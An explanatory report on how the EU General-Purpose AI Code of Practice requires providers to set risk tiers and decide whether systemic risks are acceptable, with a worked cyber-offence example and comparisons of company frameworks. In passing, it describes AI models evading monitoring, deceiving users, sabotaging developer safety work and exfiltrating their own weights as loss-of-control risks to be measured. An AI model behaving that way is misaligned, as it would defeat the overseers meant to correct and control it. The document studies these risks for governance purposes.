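# Deciding when systemic risk is acceptable under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

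## The legal duty and the Code's place in it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show that their AI models comply with the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. From here on, "the Code" means the Safety and Security Chapter, which concerns only the developers of the most capable models. Under Commitment 4, a company decides whether its model's risks are acceptable, using criteria it has written itself, and continues only if it decides they are.

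The company gets to write those criteria because the Act requires developers of such models to reduce large-scale risks but does not specify how much reduction is enough.

### Which models carry the duty

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into many kinds of product. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a much smaller group, have further duties.

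Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three features. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies and users who build on the model. Because high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, the threshold for them rises as those models improve.

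Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways, as the law firm Steptoe explained in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. First, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations, counted over the whole of training). A provider above this threshold may still argue that its model lacks such capabilities. Second, the Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

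The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code expected the duty to apply to about 5 to 15 providers. Their statement opens the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as mid-2025 examples of the models covered. They also warned that the compute threshold might soon cover more than the most advanced models, since some estimates put hundreds of models above it within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest it. The number of providers matters for Commitment 4 because a regulator can read a dozen detailed risk justifications individually, but could hardly do so with hundreds.

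### A duty to mitigate, with no level attached

As the EU adopted it in 2024, Article 55(1) gives these providers four duties:

- to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources, whether the risks stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
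- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

None of these sets a level of risk at which the duty ends. "Mitigate" requires a reduction without specifying its size, so a provider that cuts the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth has mitigated it, and so has one that cuts it a thousandfold. Article 56, which governs codes of practice, does not set a level either. It directs the AI Office to see that codes cover the measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks, in proportion to those risks and with regard to their severity and probability. Proportionality requires a provider to work harder on larger risks but does not define when it has done enough.

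The Act uses the idea of acceptable risk elsewhere, in Article 9(5), which covers high-risk AI systems, meaning applications in sensitive uses such as exam scoring or sorting job applications. Risk management for such a system must bring the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". The phrase comes nearly unchanged from the EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation. It sets no numerical limit and does not specify who judges, though in practice the provider judges first because it runs the risk management.

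Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a finding on each identified systemic risk and another on the overall systemic risk. Article 9(5) sets the same double test, but the legislature wrote it only for high-risk systems, and it does not apply to models as such. In effect, the Code attaches that test to Article 55.

### Thresholds before the Code

By the time the drafters came to fill this gap, many of the likely signatories had already promised to set their own risk levels. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted in May 2024. Each company undertook to publish thresholds at which severe risks from a model, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", and to explain how it had set them. It also undertook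 not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. Anthropic had already published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI did so that December.

Companies set their own risk thresholds under both the Seoul text and the Code, but the Code changes what they have to justify. Under the Seoul text, a company defines which risks would be intolerable and does not have to justify accepting risks below that threshold. The Code requires a provider to justify its finding that each risk, and all of them together, are acceptable. The Code is weaker on outside input. The Seoul companies agreed that their thresholds should draw on input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, whereas Measure 1.1 requires a provider only to describe whether, and by what process, such input influences its decision to proceed.

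### Signing and not signing

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that thirteen independent experts developed the Code's three chapters with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics and civil society organisations. On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, from the digital-policy site CADE. The AI Board, in which the member states sit, agreed that the Code was adequate, and the Code remained voluntary.

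Signing mostly simplifies a company's relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission then focuses its enforcement on whether the company adheres to it. The Commission also promised to treat a signatory that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. A signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. Updates will not bind signatories automatically, since the Office will invite them to sign again.

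Under the current wording of Article 53(4), given in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider is legally presumed to comply only if it complies with a harmonised European standard. Signing the Code does not create that presumption, and providers can rely on a code of practice only until such a standard is published. Article 55(2) sets the same rule for systemic-risk duties.

A provider that does not sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission suggests that the provider do a gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code's, and warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that rejects Commitment 4 therefore still has to explain how it decides that a risk is low enough, although the AI Office cannot hold it to the Code's procedure.

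The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It also lists xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security Chapter and so has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The list has shrunk since the start, when Euronews counted 26 names in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Commitment 4 probably has little practical effect for most signatories, because the Commission regards the Safety and Security Chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers whose models fall under Article 55, though others may sign it.

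Meta is the most prominent company to have refused to sign the Code. The big Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, are also missing from the list of signatories. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His complaint has some basis in the case of Commitment 4, since the word "acceptable" does not appear in Article 55. But a provider with an open-ended duty to mitigate has to stop mitigating at some point, and the Code mainly requires it to write down where and why. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question authoritatively.

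### The timetable

The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that first year as a grace period for working with the Office. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

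According to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, soon after gaining its powers, and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, called the Office's approach before August "very cooperative".

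The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left these dates unchanged. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 9(5), until 2 December 2027 for most such systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products, as Verdict reported in *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The acceptability test in the voluntary Code will thus have been in use for more than two years before the statutory test applies to anyone.

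### Four risks and a cycle of four steps

Appendix 1.4 of the Code names four risks that every signatory must assess, whatever else it finds:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is the danger that a model makes it much easier to carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials, or makes the result much worse.
- Loss of control is the danger that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
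- Cyber offence is the danger that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation is the danger that a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

For these four risks, the provider must set systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels defined at least by what the model can do. It must also look for other systemic risks itself, using evidence about similar models, past incidents and information from the AI Office.

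Measure 1.2 prescribes a cycle. First, the provider identifies the systemic risks that stem from the model and develops scenarios for each. Next, it analyses each risk by gathering information that does not depend on the model, testing the model, modelling how harm could occur, and estimating the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate need not be a number. A provider could, for example, rate the probability "unlikely" and the impact "high". Finally, the provider determines whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safety or security mitigations, such as output filters or better protection against theft of the model, and begins again with identification.

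The provider of a hypothetical model with strong microbiology knowledge would identify biological risk, since the appendix names it. It might write a scenario in which a small group without laboratory training tries to culture a pathogen. The provider would test how much the model helps beyond what the group could find online, then combine the results with other evidence to estimate harm. If the estimate did not meet the provider's criteria, it might block certain answers or limit access to vetted users. It would then have to repeat the cycle with the new safeguards in place before releasing the model.

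The provider must complete the full cycle at least once before placing the model on the market. The provider repeats the cycle when the reasons for judging the risks acceptable no longer hold, or when the model's use or its integration into other systems changes materially. The provider can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Between full cycles, the provider runs lighter evaluations at set trigger points, such as after a given amount of training compute, and monitors the model once it is in use.

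The Safety and Security Framework is a standing document that sets out the provider's acceptance criteria and how it manages systemic risk. The provider must give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before releasing a model, the provider also gives the Office a Model Report justifying its finding that the model's systemic risks are acceptable.

Within the cycle, a provider whose model fails the acceptance criteria in its own Framework can only abandon the model or reduce the risks until they meet those criteria.

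## Setting risk tiers and other acceptance criteria

Measure 4.1 sets the form of the acceptance criteria but lets the provider decide how strict they are. Point (1) covers the criteria themselves, which will usually be systemic risk tiers. Point (2) requires the provider to describe how it will use them, and point (3) requires it to justify why this use ensures that the risks are acceptable.

### What counts as a tier

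The provider needs tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. It defines them by model capabilities and may add propensities (what the model tends to do, such as deceiving users), risk estimates or other suitable metrics. For example, a tier for loss of control could combine the ability to work unsupervised for days with a measured tendency to evade monitoring.

The Code requires tiers to be measurable but does not define the word. "The model gives significant help to attackers" would not qualify until the provider specified who gets the help, with which task, and what result counts as significant. Making a tier measurable can also leave out part of its original definition, as in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Its cyber tier covers a model that could carry out damaging attacks by itself for no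 more than it would cost to hire human experts. The template treats this tier as reached when the model can, half the time, "solve offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours". The test is clear but omits cost. A model could meet this test while costing ten times as much as a human, or fall short of it while being cheap enough to launch thousands of simpler attacks.

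The template's tier for sabotage, in which a model undermines safety work inside the company that built it, is less measurable. It lists five unacceptable outcomes, such as the model helping to get its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company, and suggests only that a model would probably need to be highly reliable on long projects to carry out sabotage. METR warns that its descriptions do not always show how to measure a tier.

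At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. Otherwise, once a model had passed every tier, no further gain in ability could trigger a criterion. The text does not specify how far away the unreached tier should be, so a provider could meet this requirement with a tier too remote to give useful warning.

The tiers must also be "appropriate", which the Code's glossary (Future of Life Institute edition) defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider can meet that standard through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The glossary defines best practice as what providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk accept as best, so industry practice helps set the standard.

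Point (1) has one exception. A provider may use "other appropriate systemic risk acceptance criteria" if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four specified ones. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, so it needs measurable capability tiers even if they are hard to write. A provider might run a randomised trial in which the model tries to change strangers' minds on a policy question, and set the tier at the point where it outperforms trained campaigners.

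Points (2) and (3) turn a list of tiers into a rule for deciding whether risk is acceptable. Point (2) requires the provider to specify what happens when a model reaches a tier, for example a review or a block on release until certain safeguards are working. Point (3) is the most demanding part of the measure because it uses the verb "ensures". The provider has to explain why a model that passes its criteria poses an acceptable risk, both for each systemic risk and overall, and cannot just show that its tiers resemble a competitor's.

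### What else the Framework must contain

Measure 1.1(2) requires the provider's Framework to include the criteria, their justification, and a high-level description of the mitigations the provider "would need to implement once each systemic risk tier is reached". This wording covers safeguards that do not exist yet, so a provider may write that a high tier would need them.

The word "once" leaves the timing of safeguards unclear, and security added after a model's weights are stolen can't protect them. METR's template ties each safeguard to a stage. Before the developer builds a model that reaches the cyber tier, it must have security that meets SL3, a level defined by the research organisation RAND that the template describes as stopping theft by most malicious attackers. Before it offers the model to outsiders, it must have identity checks for users of the advanced cyber abilities, monitoring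 for criminal use, and filters on inputs and outputs. For models that can automate AI research, the template also requires safeguards before the company uses the model internally, including limits on the model's access to code and data.

For each risk with tiers, the Framework must also include an estimate of when the provider reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The provider can give a range or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other providers, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. The forecast is useful because strong security takes a long time to build, so the provider needs to start before its model reaches the tier.

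The deadlines are less demanding. The provider must confirm its Framework (obtain the internal approvals) within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in this class, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. A company writing its first Framework may therefore already have test results when it decides where to set the tiers.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

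The drafters based the tiers on capabilities, taking a position in an existing debate about how to set thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add safety measures. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, it might specify that a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

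Other industries mostly use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers the risk from a plant unacceptable if a member of the public's yearly chance of being killed by it is above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million.

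The case for risk thresholds is that they directly limit what people care about, which is the risk of harm. A capability threshold can be set for an ability that turns out to be harmless, and thresholds for different abilities can correspond to quite different levels of danger. Risk thresholds let a company measure biological and cyber risk in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

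The main argument against hard limits on estimated risk is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst harms are rare, and some routes to harm will not have occurred to anyone. The necessary information is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. A hard limit also gives companies a reason to estimate low, and the uncertainty leaves them plenty of room to do so. Somebody still has to choose the limit, and even industries with long safety records disagree about where to set it. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

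Capability thresholds avoid much of this because testing what a model does involves far less guesswork. But according to the paper, companies setting them tended to ask whether an ability could possibly lead to large-scale harm and to neglect how likely that was, which can make the thresholds too strict.

The paper recommends combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company should first decide how much risk it would accept, then model how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and then set its capability thresholds at the point where the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. It would rely mainly on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions. Measure 4.1 is broadly similar. Markus Anderljung, one of the paper's three authors, later served as a vice-chair in the group that drafted the Code, though this does not show that the idea came from the paper.

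The Code differs from the paper in two ways. First, it does not require the provider to state a risk limit. The provider must use its estimate of each risk in the acceptance determination, but no clause requires a figure or a category to compare the estimate with. Second, the paper would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the abilities bring large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. That would be hard to defend under point (3) of the Code, since a provider whose own estimates point to too much risk can hardly claim that its tiers ensure an acceptable level of risk.

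The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) put more weight on defining an unacceptable level of risk, which it argued "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". It suggested that tiers could classify AI systems by their expected harm, with specific mitigations for each tier. Under the Code, a provider could add expected harm to a capability tier, but could not define tiers by expected harm alone for any of the four specified risks.

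### A worked example for cyber offence

The risk tiers below are an invented example. The provider has a private set of hacking tasks and has measured how long they take professional security testers. It runs these tasks on a version of the model without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

| Tier | Test | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solves at least half of the tasks that take a median expert one hour | Training to refuse clearly criminal requests; automated monitoring of use |
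| 2 | Solves at least half of the tasks that take a median expert eight hours | Identity checks for advanced cyber use; filters on inputs and outputs; staff review of flagged accounts; security against most thieves before training ends |
| 3 | Breaks into a defended copy of a power company's network and takes control of its equipment, unaided, at least once in 30 attempts; the job takes one expert about a month | Advanced cyber abilities only for vetted defenders; weights held on isolated machines |

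A low success rate is enough to meet the Tier 3 test because an attacker can try again. If a model succeeds one time in ten, ten independent attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success. The provider uses 30 attempts because a model with that success rate would succeed at least once about 96% of the time.

The provider's best model solves 60% of the eight-hour tasks and has never completed the network attack, so it is in Tier 2.

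As an example of the justification, suppose the provider decides that its model should cause no more than one additional billion-euro cyberattack per century, or 0.01 a year. It assumes that 50 criminal groups would use the model for such an attack if they could.

- At Tier 1, the model raises each group's yearly chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. Across 50 groups that is 0.005 extra attacks a year, half the limit.
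- At Tier 2, the increase is 0.1 percentage points, which gives 0.05 extra attacks a year, or five times the limit. If the Tier 2 safeguards stop nine groups in ten, the figure falls back to 0.005.
- At Tier 3, the increase is 2 percentage points, which gives one extra attack a year. The Tier 2 safeguards would still leave 0.1, ten times the limit. The provider would have to stop 99 groups in 100 just to reach the limit, which is why it restricts access so heavily.

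So Tier 2 begins where the risk first needs strong safeguards, and Tier 3 where those safeguards are no longer enough.

The same arithmetic shows why a provider cannot judge from a model's capability tier alone whether its risk is acceptable. Suppose a second company has an equally capable model but sells it only to a few banks, and expects at most one criminal group to get access. Even without the Tier 2 safeguards, its model adds 0.001 attacks a year, a tenth of the limit. A third company publishes the weights of an equally capable model for anyone to download. Users can remove the filters, so its safeguards may stop almost nobody, leaving the figure near 0.05 attacks a year. All three models are in Tier 2, but the third could add about 50 times as many attacks as the second.

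These estimates all depend on the number of groups, which the provider guessed. If the true number is 500, every figure is ten times too low and Tier 2 no longer passes, even with its safeguards. A company is badly placed to know this number because, as Koessler and colleagues argue, it lacks the relevant intelligence. The calculation is still worth doing because it lets the AI Office see which guess the conclusion depends on and challenge it.

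Checked against Measure 4.1, the ladder does fairly well:

- The tiers rest on capabilities, as point (1) requires.
- Each tier has a numerical test that another team could repeat.
- The model has not reached Tier 3.
- The provider has not tried to substitute other criteria, which it could not do for cyber offence.
- For point (2), the provider still has to add a rule, such as "we release a model in a tier only when all that tier's mitigations work in testing". It must also explain how the cyber finding feeds into the finding on overall risk, which a ladder for one risk cannot settle.
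- The arithmetic supplies the justification for point (3), as far as the guesses hold.

The ladder has a weakness under "appropriate", because all three tests measure what the model can do alone. The Code's definition of cyber offence also includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, and a model that is mediocre at hacking might still be excellent at teaching it. METR's template notes the same gap and suggests that developers consider further tiers based on uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's results. The provider could add a trial to Tier 2 in which novices attempt the one-hour tasks with either the model or an ordinary search engine. The model would also reach the tier if novices using it succeeded at least twice as often as those using the search engine.

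For Measure 1.1(2), the table gives the mitigations, but the provider still needs a forecast. Suppose its model now solves ten-hour tasks half the time, and the length of task its models can handle has doubled every four to six months. A month of expert work is about 160 hours, so reaching it would take four more doublings, or 16 to 24 months. Tier 3 requires only an occasional success, so the model will probably reach it sooner, and the provider should say so in the forecast.

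### A model that reaches the top tier

If the next model breaks into the power company's network in 2 of 30 attempts, it will have reached every tier the provider has defined. The tiers will then no longer satisfy point (1), and the provider will need to add a Tier 4.

METR's template deals with this case for chemical and biological weapons, with a tier for models that give non-experts significant help towards weapons that could kill more than 100 people. A note adds that companies whose models have already reached this tier need a second one, and suggests setting it at models that could raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme. The tier leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, on the grounds that radiological weapons would kill relatively few people and nuclear material is too hard to obtain. Since the Code's specified risk covers all four kinds of weapon, a provider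 copying the tier should include that reasoning in its own Framework.

The problem is that the provider writes the new tier when it already has a finished model and a release date. It could set Tier 4 only slightly higher, or decide that the test for Tier 3 was unrealistic and redefine that tier so that the model has not reached it. Redefining the tier would sometimes be right, because early tests are often unrealistic.

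The Code guards against abuse by requiring providers to document changes to their Frameworks and share them with the AI Office. Under Measure 1.3, each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the provider changed the Framework. Measure 1.4 requires the provider to give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. The provider must also reassess its Framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate. These rules make it difficult to change a Framework quietly, but they do not stop a provider from changing it to suit its own interests.

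A provider whose model reaches Tier 3, the top tier, can still go ahead if the safeguards for that tier bring the risk to an acceptable level. In the worked example, this would mean restricting the advanced cyber abilities to vetted defenders.

### A benchmark that saturates

A benchmark saturates when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Suppose the new model solves 98% of the eight-hour tasks. The provider knows that the model is in Tier 2, but cannot tell from these tasks whether it can do 20 hours of work or 200. If the provider's only other test were a set of ten-hour tasks, it could honestly claim only that it had not yet shown the model to be in Tier 3, not that the model was well short of it.

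Writing longer tasks would help, but they cost more to build and to time with human experts. METR's template uses a cheaper method for its chemical and biological weapons tier. When the template came out, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each decided, as a precaution, that their model might have reached their own version of that tier. METR presumes that any model with similar scores on the biological benchmarks has reached the tier too, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much the model helps real people, shows otherwise.

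This way of writing a tier works well when a test is saturated, because a full score counts against the provider until it produces better evidence. If a model reached a tier only when somebody proved it dangerous, a worse test would keep the model below the tier for longer. Both kinds of tier count as measurable under point (1). The Code leaves the choice between them to the provider, and that choice probably affects the outcome more than the exact score at which the tier begins.

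### A risk to fundamental rights

Discrimination shows the limits of tiers most clearly. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic, so they all needed tiers for it. The third draft moved rights risks to an optional list, on the grounds that other parts of the AI Act and laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation would handle them better. The digital-rights organisation CDT replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that existing EU digital law does not deal with the rights risks from general-purpose models, so the Code needed specific protections.

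In the final Code, non-discrimination and privacy appear only as examples that a provider must draw on when it lists possible risks. The provider then decides whether each risk is systemic, which requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider could argue that discrimination is not specific to the most capable models, because weaker models discriminate too, and drop the risk before reaching Measure 4.1.

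If the provider does identify the risk of discrimination, it may be able to show that tiers do not suit that risk, because discrimination depends more on a model's tendencies and where people use it than on how capable it is. The provider could still run tests. For example, it might give the model 10,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and find that it shortlists 31% of one group and 29% of the other. But this test would cover only one of thousands of uses, and it is hard to say how large a gap would be acceptable, since a person rejected because of their surname has just as strong a complaint when the average gap is smaller.

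Koessler and colleagues recognise both difficulties. They accept that harms such as discrimination and disinformation need new metrics, but argue that regulators and companies should not neglect these harms for that reason. They also note that risk thresholds tend towards a utilitarian view, in which total harm and benefit matter most, and that other criteria may reflect fairness or rights better. One such criterion requires a company to reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Another requires the company to use the best available technology, and a third depends on the consent of the people affected. Regulators can also build fairness into thresholds. For example, US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools and hospitals.

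A workable criterion for the job-application case might combine several of these. The provider could commit to the best available methods for reducing bias, set a stricter limit on the gap in sensitive uses such as hiring, and consult groups representing the people affected. Point (1) does not require this kind of criterion to be measurable, but points (2) and (3) still require the provider to explain how the criterion leads to a decision and why meeting it ensures an acceptable risk. This is much harder to explain when the criterion is a process rather than a number.

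### How the rule changed between drafts

Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the three drafts that preceded the final text to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The drafts and the final text all required risk tiers, but the purpose of the tiers changed considerably.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) called risk tiers "tiers of severity". Signatories would sort dangerous capabilities, propensities and other sources of risk into these tiers, including at least one at which the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", a phrase close to the language of the Seoul commitments. They would plan mitigations to keep risks below the intolerable level and describe how they would minimise risk beyond that. The drafters left open what the tiers should be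 and whether a standard was emerging. They also wondered whether "severity" was the wrong word, given that risk combines severity with probability.

The second draft of the Code came closest to setting common limits. For each identified risk, signatories would have had to define a tier at which the risk would be unacceptable, "potentially in the absence of appropriate safety and security mitigations", and justify their choice. Where possible, they would have defined their tiers on a fixed scale that allowed comparison between companies. They would also have followed any AI Office guidance, including guidance on the unacceptable level, so the Office could have influenced where that level was set.

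That draft was also more flexible than the final Code about what a tier measures. A provider could define tiers by capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or how people would use the model, so a pure risk threshold would have been allowed even for biological weapons. The draft's requirements on mitigations were stricter, since the provider had to describe the conditions under which mitigations might fail and, where appropriate, say that none yet existed. It also required forecasts for every tier the provider had not reached, with milestones to watch for, whereas the final Code requires a forecast only for moving past the highest tier reached.

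The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced the term "systemic risk acceptance criteria". Signatories would compare the results of their analysis with criteria they had set in advance, and use the comparison to help decide whether to proceed. A Lexis+ news summary reports that providers were to separate risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers, as part of judging whether mitigation made a risk acceptable. Hugging Face, which hosts many open AI models, welcomed the measure on acceptance criteria in its comments, *EU AI Act*, because it would make release decisions more transparent.

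Measure 4.1 dropped the split and does not require the provider to label any tier unacceptable. Instead, the provider must have a tier that its model has not reached, explain how it uses its tiers, and justify why this use ensures that risk is acceptable. The provider now decides whether a risk is acceptable when it assesses a particular model, taking into account that model's safeguards and a safety margin.

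The change makes sense because "unacceptable" in the second draft could mean unacceptable without safeguards, so a company could still release a model in an unacceptable tier once it had added enough of them. The label triggered mitigations but gave little information about the remaining risk, which can vary fiftyfold within one tier, as the three companies in the worked example show.

But the final Code also lost something useful. The second draft required a provider to write down, for every risk, a level it would not accept without safeguards, and to place that level on a shared scale where possible. Under the final Code, a provider can give every tier its own mitigations without any tier ruling out release, and can set its Tier 2 at a different level of risk from a competitor's. The requirement in point (3) partly compensates for this, but it produces an argument for the AI Office to evaluate,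 whereas the earlier rule would have produced a threshold that outsiders could see and compare.

A provider may still name an unacceptable tier voluntarily. METR's template continues to use the phrase "unacceptable systemic risk tier" in places, perhaps because METR based an earlier version on the third draft. For chemical and biological weapons, the template also includes a flat prohibition on releasing a model in that tier with openly available weights.

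## The tiers that providers have published

Several signatories now publish two documents about dangerous capabilities, a voluntary safety policy and a text written for regulators. A large part of the reason is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which since 1 January 2026 has required developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Some companies use a single text to satisfy both SB 53 and the Code.

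### Who has published what

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offence, AI sabotage and loss of control, and sets capability tiers for these risks. The company uses it for California's SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements", but does not name the Code.

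Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dates from 2023, remains in force as a voluntary statement of best practice, but tiers have become less prominent in it. The main chapters of the July 2026 version cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. An appendix of notes now covers the AI Safety Levels, the company's original tiers of safeguards.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under Californian law and the "publicly available summary" of its Framework under the Code. OpenAI also has a Preparedness Framework, in which it manages what it considers the most serious risks, using its own definitions. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI explained that the governance framework builds on the Preparedness Framework and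 shows how the company's practices align with the Code, but did not mention tiers or acceptance criteria.

Google DeepMind keeps everything in one document, its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1. In September 2025, about seven weeks after the Act's duties for these models began to apply, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the previous version added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The opening chapters of the current version use much the same vocabulary as Commitment 4 but do not cite the Code.

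xAI rewrote its text within six months. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) discussed two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and outlined "quantitative thresholds" that the company might use. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, refers to the Code by name, adopts all four specified risks and closely follows the Code's rule on acceptance.

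An appendix to Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out capability thresholds, including ones for offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy and loss of control. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds: Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and xAI. The nine include Meta, which refused to sign the Code, but not Mistral AI, which signed both the Code and the Seoul commitments.

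### Cyber offence and loss of control

The table compares the texts of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Google DeepMind has no category called loss of control. Its nearest equivalent combines a model's ability to do machine-learning research with misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions.

| Provider and risk | Tiers and the test for reaching them | Mitigations that follow | Does any tier rule out going ahead? |
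|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber offence | Tier 1: help equivalent to public sources, or material help with known attack methods. Tier 2: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Tier 3: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | None tied to a tier; safeguards in proportion to the risk | No. OpenAI withholds a model while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
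| OpenAI, loss of control | Tier 1: reliable on multi-step tasks but below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted cases. Tier 2: roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of detection. Tier 3: beats the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control | As above | As above |
| Google DeepMind, cyber offence | Critical Capability Level: the minimum abilities a model needs to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route | A recommended level of security for the weights; release safeguards supported by a safety case | No. Release depends on remaining risk and security; further development depends on security alone |
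| Google DeepMind, research ability and misalignment | Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness; Critical Capability Levels for machine-learning research | As above at the critical levels; at the tracked level, adequate security and either safeguards or evidence that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies | No. Release and high-risk internal use depend on remaining risk and security; further development depends on security alone |
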